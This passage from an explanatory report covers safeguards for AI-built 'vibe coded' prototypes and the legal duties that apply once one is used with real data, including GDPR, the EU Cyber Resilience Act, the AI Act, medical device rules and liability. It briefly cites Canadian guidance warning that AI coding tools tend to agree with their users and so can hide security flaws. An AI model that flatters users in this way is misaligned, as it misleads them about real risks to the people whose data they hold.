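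Making checks convenient won't be enough where people have a strong reason to hurry, so important checks also need technical enforcement. At epilot, for example, permissions now let only engineers merge code. A company can also allow only approved applications to connect to its live customer data, so an employee could build an unapproved tool but couldn't connect it to the customer database. Staff could still type customers' names into an outside app, so the company also needs to find out what they are using and offer them something better.

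A solo founder has no employer to provide any of this, so the app builder's defaults and scanner may be the only checks, and a founder who dislikes them can move to another platform. App builders that compete on publishing speed have a commercial reason to keep their checks light.

### How much has anyone tested?

People recommend safeguards for vibe coding far more often than they test them. Siddeeq and colleagues counted 272 mentions of safeguards in 151 sources, excluding background material. Of these mentions, 149 only recommend a safeguard, 85 describe one in use and 38 evaluate one.

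| Safeguard | Evaluations | Beneficial | Mixed | Failed or left the problem in place | No separate result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated validation and testing | 22 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Human review | 15 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Running code in a restricted environment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluations in this table measured different things, so the counts don't show whether human review works better than automated testing, even though it looks better here. Several of the beneficial results come from tests of a whole tool that included a safeguard, so it's impossible to tell how much the safeguard contributed. Of the 38 evaluations, 30 come from sources that weren't peer-reviewed, many of them reports about tools or systems.

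Guidance on when to avoid vibe coding comes closest to a rule for promoting a prototype to production. Only 20 sources offer such guidance, and the review found no evaluation of it. Siddeeq and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain how well each safeguard works, so a company that adopts risk tiers or a two-person rule should record what its checks catch and what still goes wrong after release.

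## What do law and official guidance require of a prototype in use?

Calling software a prototype rarely changes the legal duties that come with using it. In the EU and the UK, data protection law applies as soon as an organisation puts real people's details into the software, however unfinished it is. Whether other laws apply depends on what the software is for, or on whether someone supplies it commercially. Some of these laws allow testing under certain conditions, but a prototype that is left running and forgotten soon breaches them.

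| Area of law | What brings the duties in | What the law leaves room for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection (EU and UK) | Handling information about identifiable people | Nothing special for prototypes, but invented data avoids the duties |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Supplying a software product commercially in the EU | Unfinished releases for a limited test period, with a visible notice |
| EU AI Act | Supplying an AI system, or using it for its intended purpose | Development and testing before that point, except tests in real-world conditions |
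| Medical device law | A medical purpose, such as calculating a dose | Some tools that a health organisation makes for its own patients |

### Data protection starts with the first real record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it cover almost anything an organisation does with information about identifiable people, including just storing it. Neither has an exemption for prototypes, trials or small numbers of users. Both leave out purely personal or household activity, so a family's private calendar falls outside them, but the swimming club's attendance page doesn't. When the first real names went into that page in week 2, the club took on these duties:

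- It needs a lawful reason to use the data and has to tell families what it does with it.
- It should collect only what it needs and delete it when the need ends.
- It has to protect the data with security that suits the risk.
- It needs a contract with any company that stores the data on its behalf, such as the app builder.
- If a breach puts people at risk, it has to notify the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours.

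The allergy and asthma notes added by week 6 are subject to stricter rules, because health information needs an extra legal ground. If the use is likely to pose a high risk, the organisation must also assess its effect on people's privacy before the use begins. A builder therefore needs to ask for approval before running a trial with real patients or customers.

The security duty is flexible, since what it requires depends on cost and current technology as well as risk. Risk here means risk to the people whose data is in the database, so an organisation can't justify leaving children's medical notes open to strangers on the grounds that only a few coaches use the page.

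Testing with invented data is the simplest way to stay outside these rules. A copy of the real customer database is still personal data, and replacing the names with codes doesn't change that if the organisation can match the codes back to people.

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a test database kept by Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. Digi had copied customers' details into the database in 2018 while repairing a server fault, then forgot to delete it. An ethical hacker got into it the following year. The court held that a company may copy data for testing if this is compatible with the reason it collected the data, but may not keep the copy once it has finished the tests and repairs. A company that abandons a prototype with real records still in it could easily break that limit on keeping copies.

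### When unfinished software counts as a product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and hardware products. It defines the manufacturer as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. A founder who markets an app written by a coding agent under their own name is therefore its manufacturer, just as if they had hired programmers.

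Many AI-built prototypes probably fall outside the Act because they are only websites. If a hairdresser with a booking site also releases a phone app that relies on the site's database, the Act covers the app as a product, along with the part of the server built for it at the hairdresser's request. The website alone could expose the same customer records, so the distinction has little to do with danger. A separate EU directive covers cloud services, but generally only those of medium-sized and larger companies.

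The supply also has to be commercial. Supplying a free app can count as commercial if its owner plans to make money through it, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, exclude software that a public body develops only for its own use. A private company's internal tool also seems to fall outside the Act, because the company doesn't supply it to anyone.

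Two provisions deal directly with unfinished work. At trade fairs and demonstrations, a maker may show a prototype that breaks the rules if a visible sign makes this clear and adds that the product won't be available until it complies. A maker may also release unfinished software to the public, on three conditions:

1. The release lasts only as long as the testing requires.
2. A visible notice tells people that the software doesn't comply with the Act.
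3. The notice also tells them that it won't be available for anything except testing.

Under the recitals, the maker should also assess the risks first and meet the security requirements as far as possible. The provision doesn't cover safety components regulated under other EU laws.

For example, a developer could offer a budgeting app to 200 volunteers for eight weeks with a notice on the first screen. If people are still using the app for their accounts two years later, labelling it "beta" does not protect the developer. This is one of the few rules that requires a maker to set an end date for a prototype. Most routes into production do not include that decision.

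Most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Software already on the market by then comes under the product requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. According to the recitals, adding an input field that needs its own checks could count as a substantial modification. Vibe-coded applications grow through requests for changes like this, so an owner who keeps prompting will probably come under the requirements before long. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidance on the less clear provisions in March 2026.

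The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, the start date given in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page by the Irish cybersecurity agency, NCSC Ireland. A manufacturer must notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when it learns of a severe security incident or of a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, as Ravia and Hammer (2026) explain in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to itcko's online guide, *Cyber Resilience Act*.

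Test releases aren't clearly exempt from this duty. Under the Act, a manufacturer places a product on the market when it first makes the product available there, and the Act describes test releases as software made available on the market. But the duty begins only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, and an owner without useful logs may never find out about it. A researcher's warning about an open database wouldn't trigger the duty by itself, because a flaw counts as actively exploited only once a malicious actor has used it.

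### Software that contains AI

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, and ordinary software doesn't become one just because an AI wrote it. The Act defines an AI system as one that, when it runs, infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. A page that adds up employees' holidays by a fixed formula doesn't do this, so it isn't an AI system even if Claude wrote every line.

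It would be strange to treat software as an AI system just because AI wrote its code, since different legal duties would then apply to two programs with identical code, depending on who wrote it. Someone could still argue for that reading, because one recital contrasts AI systems with software that follows rules set solely by people.

If the holiday page also used a language model to rank job applicants, that feature would be an AI system, and probably a high-risk one, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

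The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before anyone places a system on the market or puts it into service. But putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so the Act can cover an internal tool even where the Cyber Resilience Act would not. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A personnel department that tries its applicant-ranking prototype on invented applications is still developing it. If the department uses the ranking to decide whom to interview, it has either put the system into service or begun a real-world test. For high-risk uses, such a test needs an approved plan, a time limit and the informed consent of the people involved.

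The main duties for high-risk AI include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The delay gives the department more time to prepare, but an applicant can already rely on data protection and discrimination law.

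### A ward tool, from trial to routine use

Health care regulators look first at what software is for. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A page that only stores or displays patients' records usually isn't a device, but one that calculates a dose probably is.

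Clinicians who build tools for their own patients have some freedom, which varies by country:

- **Great Britain:** The MHRA has long taken the view that a device made and used within a single legal entity, such as one NHS trust, isn't on the market. Most device rules therefore don't apply to it.
- **EU:** Hospitals may make their own devices but have to meet the general safety requirements, document their work and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. They can't pass the device to a separate institution.
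- **United States:** Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical apps, a doctor who makes an app solely for their own practice isn't a manufacturer, and colleagues in the same group practice may use it. This changes if the doctor promotes the app to others.

All three exemptions depend on who uses the software, not how finished it is. NHS England's clinical safety standards add duties whether or not the tool is a medical device. DCB0129 covers makers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that put it into use. Both require a log of possible hazards, a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable, and a trained clinician to oversee the safety work. A trust that builds its own tool must meet both standards.

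Suppose a doctor at an English hospital uses an app builder to make a page that reminds nurses when patients on a certain antibiotic need a blood test.

| Stage | What the trust has to do |
| --- | --- |
| The doctor tries it with invented patients | Very little, as it holds no patient data and nobody's care depends on it |
| A month's trial with 12 real patients, beside the paper chart | Meet its data protection duties, and complete the clinical safety work before the trial starts |
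| Routine use, with the paper chart gone | Update the safety case, because a missed reminder could now mean a missed test |
| The doctor adds a dose calculator | Treat the page as a probable medical device and check that the in-house exemption covers it |
| A neighbouring trust asks for a copy | Meet the full device rules before supplying it, including registration with the MHRA |

The doctor can't approve the trial alone. Typing in 12 patients' details sends health records to an outside company's servers, so the trust needs a suitable contract and has to consider whether a privacy assessment is needed. If the trust hasn't approved the app builder for patient data, the doctor should keep using invented patients.

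Adding the dose calculator is probably the largest legal change to the page, because it alters the page's purpose. It may take only a single prompt, and the doctor could see it as a smaller step than the trial. Giving the neighbouring trust a copy ends the exemption, even though it requires no new code.

### Official advice on prototype code

UK government guidance sets a low standard for prototypes but limits how they can be used. Under *Making prototypes*, a page in the government's manual for public digital services, prototype code doesn't need to be secure or handle heavy traffic. However, the manual requires teams to put a password on any prototype they publish so that the public doesn't mistake it for a real service. Teams must not build live services with the government's prototyping kit, and they shouldn't simply copy prototype code into production.

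This policy applies Brooks's idea of a throwaway prototype and uses a password to keep the prototype from going into production. Staff at the Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees such services, held the same view long before AI could build an application. In *Prototyping tips* (2015), one of them called reusing prototype code "usually a false economy". The Department for Education's *Storing your code in GitHub* takes a simpler precaution, telling teams to end a prototype's name with "-prototype" so that nobody confuses it with a production service. The password is probably more effective, because colleagues can easily ignore a name once they depend on the tool.

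Government developers who use AI have stricter instructions. *AI Insights*, official advice on coding assistants last updated in December 2025, makes the programmer solely responsible for any change. Under this advice, programmers should commit only code they understand, keep changes small and have a colleague review anything that enters the main codebase. They should never handle sensitive live data in the environment where they write code.

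The advice effectively rules out vibe coding for anything that goes into a shared codebase, because a civil servant who can't program can't follow its rule about understanding the code. It was written for older tools, and refers to GPT-4 and a 2023 developer survey. Its description of the assistant as an inexperienced programmer who can't see the big picture fits the agents of late 2026 less well. The rule about live data is less dated, since SaaStr lost its records in the kind of shared environment that the advice warns about. Defra, the UK's environment department, requires AI-written code to pass the same security gates as hand-written code, so its rule doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

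Newer guidance accepts that some people will build software without reading the code, and tries to match the checks to the risk. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) places a prototype without sensitive data near the low end of a range of risk, and software that handles logins or personal information near the high end. It says review, testing and approval should increase with the risk.

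The Canadian guidance also warns that AI tools tend to agree with their users, which can hide a security problem. It suggests asking neutral questions, such as who can read a table, instead of asking the AI to confirm that the table is safe. A non-programmer can ask such questions, but the answer still needs to be tested.

Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told a security conference on 24 March 2026 that AI coding tools could become "a net positive for security" if the industry quickly developed safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. He argued that people keep writing software with the same well-known flaws, so a tool trained to avoid them would be an improvement. At about the same time, the NCSC said in a blog post that the risks of AI-generated code were intolerable for many organisations, according to ITPro's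 *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. The two positions are compatible because Horne was describing what better tools might achieve, while the post was about existing tools. In June the NCSC promoted a "vibe coding spectrum" as a way to build AI-assisted software more safely.

Many companies also use OWASP's list of the ten most serious security risks for web applications as a checklist. The 2025 edition includes "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code", but in a section of further concerns outside the ten. Tanya Janca, the edition's lead author, explains in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* that the team had no data showing that AI-generated code causes significantly more risk than human-written code. They added the entry because of professional experience and feedback from the community.

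The top item on the list, broken access control, is more useful to someone checking a prototype. It has been on every edition since 2003, but Jeff Williams, who created the list, says in the same article that almost nobody tests it. A typical application might have a hundred addresses that accept requests and up to twenty kinds of user, which makes up to 2,000 combinations to check. Most people scan with one or two kinds of user. A small prototype has far fewer combinations, so testing them all before it grows takes much less work.

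### Who is answerable when something goes wrong?

None of this guidance determines who owes what duties to a person whose data leaks. Suppose a sales assistant builds a customer list with an app builder, her employer uses it, and strangers download it. Under data protection law, the employer is normally responsible because it decides why and how to use the customers' data. A workplace rule like epilot's, that whoever triggers the agent owns the output, can settle who has to fix the fault, but the employer still has its duty to its customers.

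The employer's liability is less clear if it never knew about the tool. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data out of spite. An employee who builds an unauthorised tool to do her job faster is in a different position, since she is acting for the business. The employer would also have to explain how its customer records got into an outside application.

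The app-building platform has its own duty to secure the service it runs, so it is responsible for failures like Lovable's accidental exposure of its users' chats. Responsibility for a missing access rule inside a customer's application is harder to assign. Lovable's position that the customer is responsible has some basis in law, because the customer decides what data to collect and why. But the customer may be unable to read the code, which the platform's AI wrote and the platform's scanner may have passed. Data protection law separates the organisation that makes decisions about the data from the company that handles it on the organisation's behalf, and a platform that also designs the software doesn't fit this division well.

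Product law has the same difficulty. The Cyber Resilience Act places the main duties on manufacturers and lesser ones on importers and distributors, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act is rewriting the rules of digital products safety*. Merely hosting software on an open repository or a collaboration platform doesn't make a company a distributor. An app builder also generates the code and puts the application online, but the customer still markets it.

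A new EU directive on product liability makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by a defective product even if they weren't at fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including online software. Claims can cover injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but a data leak alone isn't enough for a claim. A founder who can't program could therefore owe compensation for a fault he had no means of noticing. It is doubtful whether the equivalent UK law, from 1987, treats software supplied on its own as a product.

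The founder might want to pass the cost on to the company whose AI wrote the faulty code. Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer. But a coding agent isn't part of the finished application the way a brake is part of a car, so a court would first have to decide whether the agent, or the code it wrote, counts as a component.
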